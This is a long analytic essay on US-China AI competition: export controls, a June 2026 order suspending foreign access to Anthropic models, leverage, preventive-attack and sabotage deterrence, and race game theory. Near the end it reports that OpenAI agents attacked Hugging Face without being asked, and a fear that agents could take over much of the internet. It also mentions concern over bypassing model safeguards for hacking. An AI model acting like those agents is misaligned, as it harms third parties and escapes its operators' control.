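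The strongest reply to Ding is that AGI, unlike machine tools, could supply the expertise needed to adopt it. It could rewrite a company's software, redesign its work and teach its staff. The country with the best AI might then also be the fastest to adopt it. This would speed up adoption far more in software than in factories or in anything that requires a change in the law. However, a follower's AI would also help with adoption, and a model seven months behind the frontier may be good enough to reorganise an accounts department.

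It is hard to say whether China or the United States is ahead in AI adoption today, because neither China's strategy of wide deployment nor the higher revenue of American AI companies measures actual use. Almost a quarter of companies in a worldwide 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte said they used AI agents at least moderately, but the survey covered only companies that already use AI, and this figure does not separate American firms from Chinese ones. A fair comparison would measure how much work firms in each country hand over to AI and what they gain from it.

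Ding has compared the competition to a sprint to develop advanced AI followed by a marathon to put it to use. Jackson (2026) points out in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, that those who put AI to use also suffer accidents, such as agents that leak secrets or delete a company's code. In the Deloitte survey that the paper reports, only one in five firms had mature rules for governing autonomous agents. A country that starts later but has fewer or less damaging accidents could gain more in total.

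How long a more careful follower takes to overtake the leader depends heavily on the lead. Suppose AI earns the leader five units of income a year and accidents cost it two, while the follower earns four and loses half a unit. The leader then gains three units a year and the follower 3.5. A follower that starts one year late overtakes the leader's total gain seven years after the leader began, and one that starts three years late does so after 21 years. Better management of accidents could plausibly cancel a lead of months, but a lead of years would give the leader a long time to learn from its mistakes.

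### Chokepoints

Economic growth makes a country stronger regardless of who its customers are, but its leverage over them depends on how much they would lose if it stopped supplying them and how quickly they could find another supplier.

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how states can use economic networks as leverage over other countries. Many international networks run through a few central hubs, because everyone wants to join the network that everyone else already uses. A state with legal power over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. One such hub is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012, it disconnected Iranian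 banks under European and American pressure. Iran could not quickly build a replacement, because a payment network is useless until other countries' banks join it.

Frontier AI shares some of SWIFT's features. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Most countries therefore cannot build a frontier model. The resemblance to SWIFT is weaker in that a company can switch AI models without persuading its trading partners to switch too.

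A company that hosts an AI model also learns a good deal about its users. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to let it keep their data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This is a reasonable security measure, but a foreign ministry using Fable would leave a month of its questions and documents with an American company. If an American court or agency could compel the company to hand them over, the United States could use the model to gather intelligence on other countries (a panopticon) as well as to cut off their access (a chokepoint).

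### The American order of June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off foreign users of an American model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive.

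The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the terms in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

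The government was apparently concerned that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards and could use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the letter gave no details that could be used to check its account.

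The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power. The letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown points out that the rule applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order covered citizens of every foreign country.

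Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June over its loss of access to Fable 5, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, including the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

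On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, writing in a post that exporting them no longer required a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, while the department kept the right to restore the restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that customers regained access on 1 July. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The case therefore did not settle whether the order was lawful.

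This shows that Washington can, within hours, stop an American company from serving foreigners. It is weaker evidence that doing so brings influence over other governments, because the United States asked nothing of its allies and the only known concessions came from Anthropic. An order that also cut off American customers would be expensive to repeat. A ban on one country would be easier to carry out than a ban on every foreign national, but the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Chinese companies allegedly used to distil Claude suggest that determined users would evade it.

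The order harmed countries that the United States had no reason to punish. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the order created uncertainty among allies and weakened their cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the producing country can withdraw access to frontier AI without notice, even from allies.

### How using leverage weakens it

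A customer that has lost access to a model, or has watched others lose it, has a reason to prepare a substitute. Suppose a company gets $100 of value a month from the best American model and could get $90 from an open-weight one, but needs a month to switch. Losing the American model for a year would cost the company $1,200 if it had no substitute, and $210 if it switched after losing access ($100 in the first month and $10 in each of the other eleven). If it had kept the open-weight model ready, it would lose $120.

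A longer lead makes the substitute worse. If the open-weight model were two years behind and worth only $40 a month, the same company would lose $760 even if it switched after a month. A lead of years could therefore give the United States much more leverage than today's lead of six to nine months, but only if the threat covered every American developer. In June, users who lost Fable 5 could still turn to OpenAI.

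Preparing a substitute also costs money. The June interruption lasted 18 days according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), or about 5% of a year. A customer that expected one such interruption every ten years should be willing to spend about half a percent of the model's yearly value on a backup each year. This would not pay for a national AI laboratory, but it might pay for testing an open-weight model and keeping it ready. A power company that relies on AI to find intruders should pay much more, because a few days without protection could do far more harm than a few days without ordinary use.

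Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of precautions for countries without frontier developers, including negotiated guarantees of access, running models on computers under national control, sharing capacity with neighbours, and keeping open-weight models as a hedge. They do not think most countries can realistically train their own frontier models. The advice makes sense, but it does not show that many customers have switched.

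If the United States promised never to cut off an ally from American AI models, and the ally believed it, the models would become more attractive and the ally might depend on them more. But the United States could then no longer threaten to withdraw them. The more it makes such threats, the harder it becomes to win customers.

### American exports and Chinese open-weight models

The United States and China make rather different offers to foreign AI customers, and the offers expose those customers to different risks. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. China is also trying to sell whole technology systems abroad, according to JPMorganChase, alongside its cheap open-weight models.

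| What the customer gets | What the supplier's government could stop | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| American chips in its own data centre | New chips and support | The chips it already has |
| American cloud computing | The computing service | Data and software stored elsewhere |
| Access to a closed American model | The model itself, within hours | Any other models it uses |
| A downloaded Chinese open-weight model | Later versions | The model it has downloaded |

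Closed models give the supplying country the most immediate leverage and downloaded models the least. China cannot switch off a model that runs on someone else's computers, and such a model need not send China any data. JPMorganChase expects China to gain data, influence over technical standards and geopolitical leverage from supplying much of the developing world. If that happens, most of the leverage will probably come from Chinese cloud services, equipment and engineers rather than from the published models. China could also stop publishing its best models once foreign customers expect them.

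A country that downloads a Chinese model still needs chips to run it. One such model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, more than the memory of any single AI chip. A small country might have to rent computing power, and an American cloud company could be the obvious supplier. The country would then depend on China for new versions of the model and on the United States for the computing power to run it. Controls on chip sales to China also limit how much hardware Chinese companies can offer with their models.

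Woodward and Rogoyski say open-weight models are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to political pressure. Washington might, for instance, press its allies or its own cloud companies not to run Chinese models. That would protect American sales for a while, but it would also confirm customers' fear that the United States will decide which AI they can use, and give them another reason to buy their own chips.

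### When being best matters most

The value of a better model depends on how much a failure costs. AISI calculated prices per task of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If, at those prices, the expensive model succeeded 95% of the time on a harder kind of task and the cheaper one 85%, the customer would pay $12.22 more for a ten-point better chance of success. That is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about $122. Many companies would pay the difference to check a legal contract, though few would to sort customer emails.

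The cheap model does better when the customer can easily tell whether an answer is right. For the price of one attempt by the expensive model, the customer can buy 44 attempts by the cheap one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 44 will succeed about 99% of the time. This method works for a programmer with a good automatic test, but not for a general choosing a strategy. It also fails when the cheap model makes the same mistake every time.

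The best model matters most where small differences decide who wins. If two companies are trying to patent the same drug, or an attacker and a defender are looking for the same software flaw, finishing second may be worth nothing, so a customer may pay almost any price for a model a few months ahead of its rival's. Most office work doesn't depend on such small differences. A tax authority that wants to answer letters in three languages gains little from a model that can also do research mathematics, and may care more about price, privacy and access that nobody can cut off.

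Having the best AI models therefore probably gives the United States the most leverage over users in advanced research, finance and cyber defence, and less over the much larger number of routine users. A two-year lead would increase that leverage at first, because cheaper models could do less of the work that customers wanted done. But as cheaper models learn to do more tasks well enough, customers have less reason to pay for the best ones. To keep its influence, the leader would have to keep finding uses that its customers valued and that two-year-old AI could not handle.

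## How rivals may respond to falling behind

The more a lead in AI is worth, the more a rival stands to gain by ending it. A country that expects to fall behind can spend more on its own research, steal or distil the leader's models, or put its nuclear forces on a more dangerous footing. It might also sabotage the leader's data centres or start a war. A lead can therefore make the leading country less secure, even if it never intends to attack anyone.

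### Why promises may not help

Suppose the United States were about to gain a large military advantage over China from AI. War would badly harm both countries, so both should prefer a deal in which China keeps the peace and the United States promises not to exploit its advantage. But once the United States was stronger, nothing would force it to keep the promise. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995. Patell and Guest cite later work by Robert Powell showing that such a shift in power can lead to war even when each side fully knows the other's motives and strength.

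A simple example shows when a declining country would gain by attacking. Two countries dispute a prize worth 1 a year forever. Each year counts for 10% less than the one before, so the whole prize is worth 10 today. If the declining country attacks now, it has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and it loses 1 from fighting whether or not it wins. Attacking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

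If the declining country waits, its rival can give it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. All the later years together are worth 9, so waiting is worth at most 1 plus 9 times the share of them the country expects to get. Attacking is the better choice if that share is below one third.

The rising country would promise a third of the prize to avoid a war. After its rise, though, it would need to offer only enough to make an attack unattractive at that point. If the declining country's chance of winning had dropped to 20%, fighting would be worth only a tenth of the prize to it, so an offer of that size would be enough to prevent an attack. A declining country that foresees this will attack now, even though both sides would be better off if the promise were kept.

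The example treats the shift in power as permanent, but a lead in AI may not last. Suppose the declining country gets nothing while its rival is ahead, then catches up and gets half the prize from then on. Waiting is better than attacking if the rival dominates for three years, but attacking is better if it dominates for four. With these numbers, a lead of months would not justify a war, even if the rival were totally dominant during that time, unless it could use the lead to stop the declining country from ever catching up.

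The example also leaves out nuclear retaliation. If a nuclear war meant a loss of 100, ten times the value of the prize, a 3% chance of one would reduce the value of attacking from 4 to 1. The declining country would then do at least as well by waiting, even if it expected to get nothing later. But a government that expected its rival to destroy it might accept a much higher risk. Real governments don't know their chances of winning, whether the new capability will arrive, or what the other side would do with it. They also have options between peace and war, such as covert sabotage.

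### When a preventive attack is likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive attack and concludes that the probability of war is low. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both versions also conclude that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

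The leader is therefore more likely to attack. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what the technology could do, and might have better weapons for an attack and better defences against retaliation. A country without AGI would have to decide whether to go to war without that knowledge. Still, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which fits the low overall estimate.

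Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in RAND's framework:

- the size and nature of the expected shift in power
- how well a preventive attack would work
- what it would cost
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, including excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger.

RAND finds that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a lagging country has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

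Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as its actual capabilities. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. In the same volume, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller warns, as Patell and Guest do, that mistaken fears could still prompt an attack.

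Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, finds little sign that either government currently expects a sudden, decisive shift in power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. These expectations could change. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power, so private ownership of the best American models may do little to reassure Beijing.

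### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from gaining a dominant lead. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) compares it to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

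Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one state built superintelligence, it would threaten other states' survival whether or not its builder kept control of it. They therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covertly sabotaging a training run to bombing data centres. They reason that a government that expected this would not try to dominate in the first place.

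Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state retaliates after an obvious attack, and if neither side attacks, nothing happens. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, based on its own judgement of how far a rival's secret research project has progressed.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. American companies already keep their best models private for months. Delaney would be surprised if a sudden algorithmic breakthrough caught China unawares, because progress has been fairly steady. But steady progress causes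 a different problem for MAIM, since no single step clearly justifies an attack if capability rises in many small steps.

Frequent monitoring would also produce false alarms. Suppose each country's intelligence service has a 1% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other is about to achieve dominance. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. Leaders might well ignore a single warning, but a government that often ignores warnings makes its threat less believable.

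Mazarr gives another reason to doubt the threat, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage would need far fewer targets, but the victim could repair the damage and improve its security. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably prevent the strike, so MAIM might encourage the leading country to hurry. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so closely that a misunderstanding could start a war.

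These are strong objections to adopting MAIM as a policy, but weaker evidence that states will refrain from sabotage, because a frightened government may try it without any doctrine. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage if they choose only once. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the incentives worse. However, Delaney argues that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, so a nuclear state has less to fear from falling behind and less reason to sabotage its rival.

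### Which beliefs make racing rational

Most countries that fall behind will probably try to catch up before they consider attacking anyone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple model to examine when trying to catch up makes sense in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a cautious pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. The first to develop AGI gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents dangers such as accidents, misuse and war.

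Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this is greater than c, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Both countries then race, although both would be better off if neither did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, neither country gains by accelerating while the other stays cautious.

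The figures in this table are illustrations. Coming first is worth 100 in every row.

| Belief | Value of coming second | Cautious country's chance if the other races | Gain from racing alone | Shared cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large first-mover advantage | 40 | 20% | 18 | 10 | Both race |
| Followers get most of the benefit | 80 | 20% | 6 | 10 | Caution can last |
| Racing barely changes who wins | 40 | 45% | 3 | 10 | Caution can last |
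| Racing is very dangerous | 40 | 20% | 18 | 25 | Caution can last |

Racing is rational for a government that thinks coming first is worth much more than coming second, that speed will largely decide who comes first, and that the added danger is modest. Chinese companies have usually matched American models within months, which suggests that coming second may be worth a good deal. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would value second place much less.

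Even where caution can last, it depends on rivals trusting each other. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should always accelerate too, because it will face the shared danger anyway and can at least improve its chance of coming first.

The model gives both countries equal chances at the start, unlike the present race. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of coming first when both choose the same pace. Racing alone would raise the leader's chance to 90%, while racing alone would raise the follower's from 20% to 50%. With the values in the table's top row, the leader would gain 6 by racing alone and the follower 18, before subtracting the 10 that each country loses when either one races. The leader would prefer that nobody raced, but the follower would race anyway, and the leader would then have to respond. A country that is ahead and content to slow down may therefore face a rival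 that still wants to race.

Cooperation becomes much harder to sustain as governments come to believe that AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn income from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. In the top row of the table, racing alone brings a net gain of 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, both countries will stay cautious only if caution earns each of them at least 0.9 a year more than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn them at least 8 a year more.

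Countries can find it easier to cooperate when they choose repeatedly whether to race, because each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks an agreement. The threat works only if each can see what the other is doing. In Root's model, however, repetition increases the incentive to compete. A country that falls far enough behind might lose the power to punish its rival later, which could explain why repetition helps less in an AI race than in ordinary bargaining. Cooperation becomes possible in the model once Root adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

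Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, so a fast and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks fast competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely to survive if each government thinks the winner will dominate the loser.

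### Making an attack less attractive

The American AI industry could make itself harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the industry more resilient and preparing defences against new AI-enabled forces that a rival might develop. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its options open, whoever gets there first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. RAND's work on preventive attack also suggests spreading AI development over several hardened data centres, so that no single site is essential.

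Suppose such measures cut the attacker's chance of success in the earlier example from 50% to 30%. Attacking would then be worth 2 instead of 4, and it would be worthwhile only if the declining country expected to get less than a ninth of the prize later. The United States can adopt this approach alone, without Beijing's trust. It also helps against covert sabotage, which threats of retaliation may not deter because the victim might not know whom to punish.

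However, resilience does not reduce a rival's fear of what the leader will do later, and may increase it, because a leader whose data centres are safe can pursue dominance with less risk. A rival that sees the leader building resilience might also attack before the work is finished. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable, so a government cannot fully pursue both.

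Mazarr proposes resilience, better intelligence, formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, and enough investment that neither side falls decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country a chance to dominate. If he is wrong, the commitments would come under strain when they were most needed.

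### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest address the commitment problem more directly, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Ordinary signals of good intentions work badly here. A penalty for breaking a commitment that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The people in charge might also change, or change their minds once they had such power.

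Spending money to show good faith would not reassure rivals, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war and so would be willing to spend as much. Public promises are somewhat better, since breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what others think.

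A more promising option is for the United States to hand over something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force. They also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, but these would need technology that does not yet exist.

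Some of their other measures could start sooner. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the gaps that let presidents delay reporting covert operations. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could also promise to use secret AI-derived weapons only against aggression, though this might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

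Rivals are unlikely to be certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. If one were, no single measure would reassure it. But suppose China sees an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it if it is possible, and an even chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The overall risk would be one in eight. Measures that halved the last probability would reduce the overall risk to one in sixteen, which might be enough to make war look more dangerous. If China also expected to catch up within a few years, the reassurance would need to hold only until then.

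### Negotiated limits

An agreement to limit AI development could prevent the shift in power, so neither side would have to trust the other with an overwhelming advantage. Abraham and colleagues stress that both countries would need a way to check compliance, since each will race if it suspects the other of racing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume from Kreps and colleagues, explain that such checks are harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities, whereas the same AI systems often serve civilian and military users. Inspectors would therefore have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.

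Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems easier to distinguish from civilian ones, for instance with separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. These measures would make some military uses easier to monitor, but a civilian system that speeds up weapons research could still change the balance of power.

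Limits on capability itself would require each country to show that it had no secret system beyond the agreed level. Patell and Guest think this might involve tracking large amounts of compute across the United States to rule out hidden data centres. A rival could use the same information to choose targets for sabotage, so a government that feared a preventive attack would have good reason to refuse to share it.

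## How to value a delay in a rival's progress

If the United States and China cannot agree on limits, each can still try to slow the other down through export controls, sabotage and better security against theft. Such measures can delay a determined rival but rarely deny it a capability permanently. Critics of the chip controls often point out that Chinese companies keep producing good models. This is evidence that the controls have not denied China advanced AI, but those models might have come much sooner without the controls.

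A policy can delay when a rival builds a model, when the rival uses it widely, or both. Suppose a Chinese company would match an American model seven months later with or without chip controls. It would then take another 12 months to get enough chips to serve China's factories and armed forces without controls, or 24 months with them. The controls would delay wide use by a year but would not delay the model.

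Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts being one or two years behind in models while it catches up in chips, and tries to get ahead by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting. If that strategy works, delaying China's models by another six months may achieve little.

### A definition

The value of a delay is the benefit of the longer lead minus the benefit of the lead that would have existed anyway, summed over time and weighted by probability, less the costs:

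V = Σ p × [B(L + D) − B(L)] − C

L is the lead without the policy, and D is the delay the policy adds. B is the benefit of a lead of a given length in a given year, and p is the probability of the circumstances in which the lead would bring that benefit. The sum covers each year and each way AI might develop. C includes lost sales, retaliation and any added risk that the rival attacks before it falls further behind.

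It is easy to forget to subtract B(L). For example, Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox during the lead the United States already had, so those repairs would not count as a benefit of a policy that lengthened the lead.

### Why the value comes in steps

Many projects that use a lead bring little benefit until they are finished. The table shows the effect of a policy that lengthens a lead from 7 months to 13. The figures are illustrative and assume that the rival can use or counter a capability as soon as its models catch up.

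| Time the leader needs | With a 7-month lead | With a 13-month lead | What the policy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Finishes 4 months early | Finishes 10 months early | Little |
| 12 months | Finishes 5 months late | Finishes 1 month early | Possibly the whole benefit |
| 10 years | Finishes over 9 years late | Finishes almost 9 years late | Almost nothing |

Other benefits of a delay grow steadily with its length. For example, an intelligence agency that can read a rival's messages gains something from every extra month of access.

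Governments also rarely know how long a project will take, so the value of a longer lead rises gradually instead of in steps. If the leader thinks a project will take between 6 and 18 months, with every length equally likely, a 7-month lead has a one in 12 chance of being long enough and a 13-month lead has a seven in 12 chance. The extra six months are worth half the benefit of success, and each adds the same amount. This is the strongest argument for David Sacks's remark, which 80,000 Hours quotes, that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". But it holds only for months within the uncertain range, so adding a month to such a lead is worth almost nothing if the project certainly needs ten years.

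### Why timing matters

A month gained just before a large advance may be worth more than a year gained long before it. One reason is that a month's lead is a larger capability gap when AI is improving faster. If AI took over AI research and made progress twelve times as fast, a month would be worth as much as a year is now.

Delays also shrink as the rival finds substitutes. If half of a delay disappears every year, a policy that gains 12 months four years before the advance will have less than one month left when the advance comes. A policy that gains one month just before the advance would do better.

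Chip controls have to start well before the period they are meant to affect, because nobody knows when a large advance will come, and chips sold years earlier may still be running when it does. Controls on access to models can take effect much faster. The American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models within hours.

Timing also matters because a policy that extends the lead now can shorten it later. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that chip controls could give the United States an advantage if transformative AI is two or three years away. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have developed its own chip industry by then, sooner than it would have without the controls, and American companies will have lost sales for no benefit. China would also depend less on chips from Taiwan, so Beijing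 might expect to lose less by attacking the island.

Suppose the United States would have a seven-month lead without controls. Controls add six months to it for the first six years, but they also speed up Chinese chipmaking, so after that the lead is six months shorter than it would have been without them. The United States would be 13 months ahead if the large advance came in year three, but only one month ahead if it came in year ten, which is too short even for the three-month project in the table.

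### If superintelligence is not imminent

In December 2025, President Trump said he would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is powerful but much weaker than the company's Blackwell B300. Jake Sullivan objected that "we are literally handing away our advantage". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends the decision, but accepts that a strict blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was only a few years away and needed chips that only the United States had. In that case, delaying China by a few years would have let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage.

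But Brookings argues that AI progress has "hit a wall", that leading models have become interchangeable, and that future gains will come from useful applications. Chinese companies can build these with Chinese chips. Zhipu (Z.ai) used only domestic chips for GLM-5, which Brookings considers similar to American models at coding. If so, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and achieve little in return. The new policy still caps exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers, and the US government takes 25% of the price.

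Sullivan and Tal Feldman agree that much depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, they argued that superintelligence, if achievable, would be hard to imitate quickly. In that case, they want Washington to tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

The evidence is against Brookings's claim, made in late February 2026, that progress has hit a wall. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks later, and Epoch AI's measurements show no plateau. The conditional argument is stronger, because a delay is worth less if superintelligence is far away. But the delay could still be worth something, since even a few months of better hacking tools can matter.

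Someone can think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon and still favour strict controls. Suppose the extra lead would be worth 100 if superintelligence arrived while the controls were working and 5 if it did not, and the controls cost 20. The controls would be worthwhile if the chance of superintelligence in that period was above about 16%. If the lead would be worth 1,000 instead of 100, a chance above about 1.5% would be enough. But the figure of 1,000 assumes that the added months would decide who gains a lasting advantage. If the longer lead was still too short for that, the controls would be worth much less, however powerful the technology.

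### What the leader can do with the time

The best use of a few extra months is probably to repair defences. When similar Chinese models appeared, maintainers had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so each further month would have allowed more fixes, provided somebody did the work. Fielding new forces usually takes years, so six more months would help mainly with software upgrades and programmes that were already nearly finished.

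A longer lead might also help the United States bargain. Anthropic argues that China is most likely to engage productively on AI safety when the American advantage is large. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for concessions, but it would lose some of the lead the controls had gained. And a rival that expects to catch up in 13 months may wait, as Stalin did when the United States proposed international control of the atomic bomb.

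The leader could instead use the time for slower, safer development. If a country that is 13 months ahead pauses for six months while its rival continues, it keeps its 13-month head start with existing models but will reach the next ones only seven months before its rival. It cannot count on a 13-month military advantage from those. People who argue that a lead would bring both military superiority and time for caution may be counting the same months twice.

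### Spending a lead on caution

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers could learn much about those dangers from today's models. He argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make AI systems behave as intended.

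Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

Amodei's extra year or two would delay the whole frontier, not just China's progress, and is longer than the American lead. If China kept its present pace, the United States could not slow down alone to gain a year without falling behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports chip controls and measures against theft and distillation.

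ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would shrink the lead less than most people think, because Chinese companies rely on following American ones. They copy methods, distill models, and buy data and training environments at lower prices once these are a few months old. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the real gap might hardly change. Limiting American compute or the use of AI in research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

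In the earlier example, China's own research moves at half today's American pace, and copying supplies the rest of its progress in proportion to the gap. If the United States slowed by a quarter, the gap would shrink from seven months of progress at today's pace to three and a half and stay there. Four years of this slowdown would delay critical capabilities by one year, and the United States would still lead. If the United States slowed by half, the gap would gradually disappear. These fractions are invented, but the example supports ChinaTalk's claim that a modest slowdown need not let China overtake the United States.

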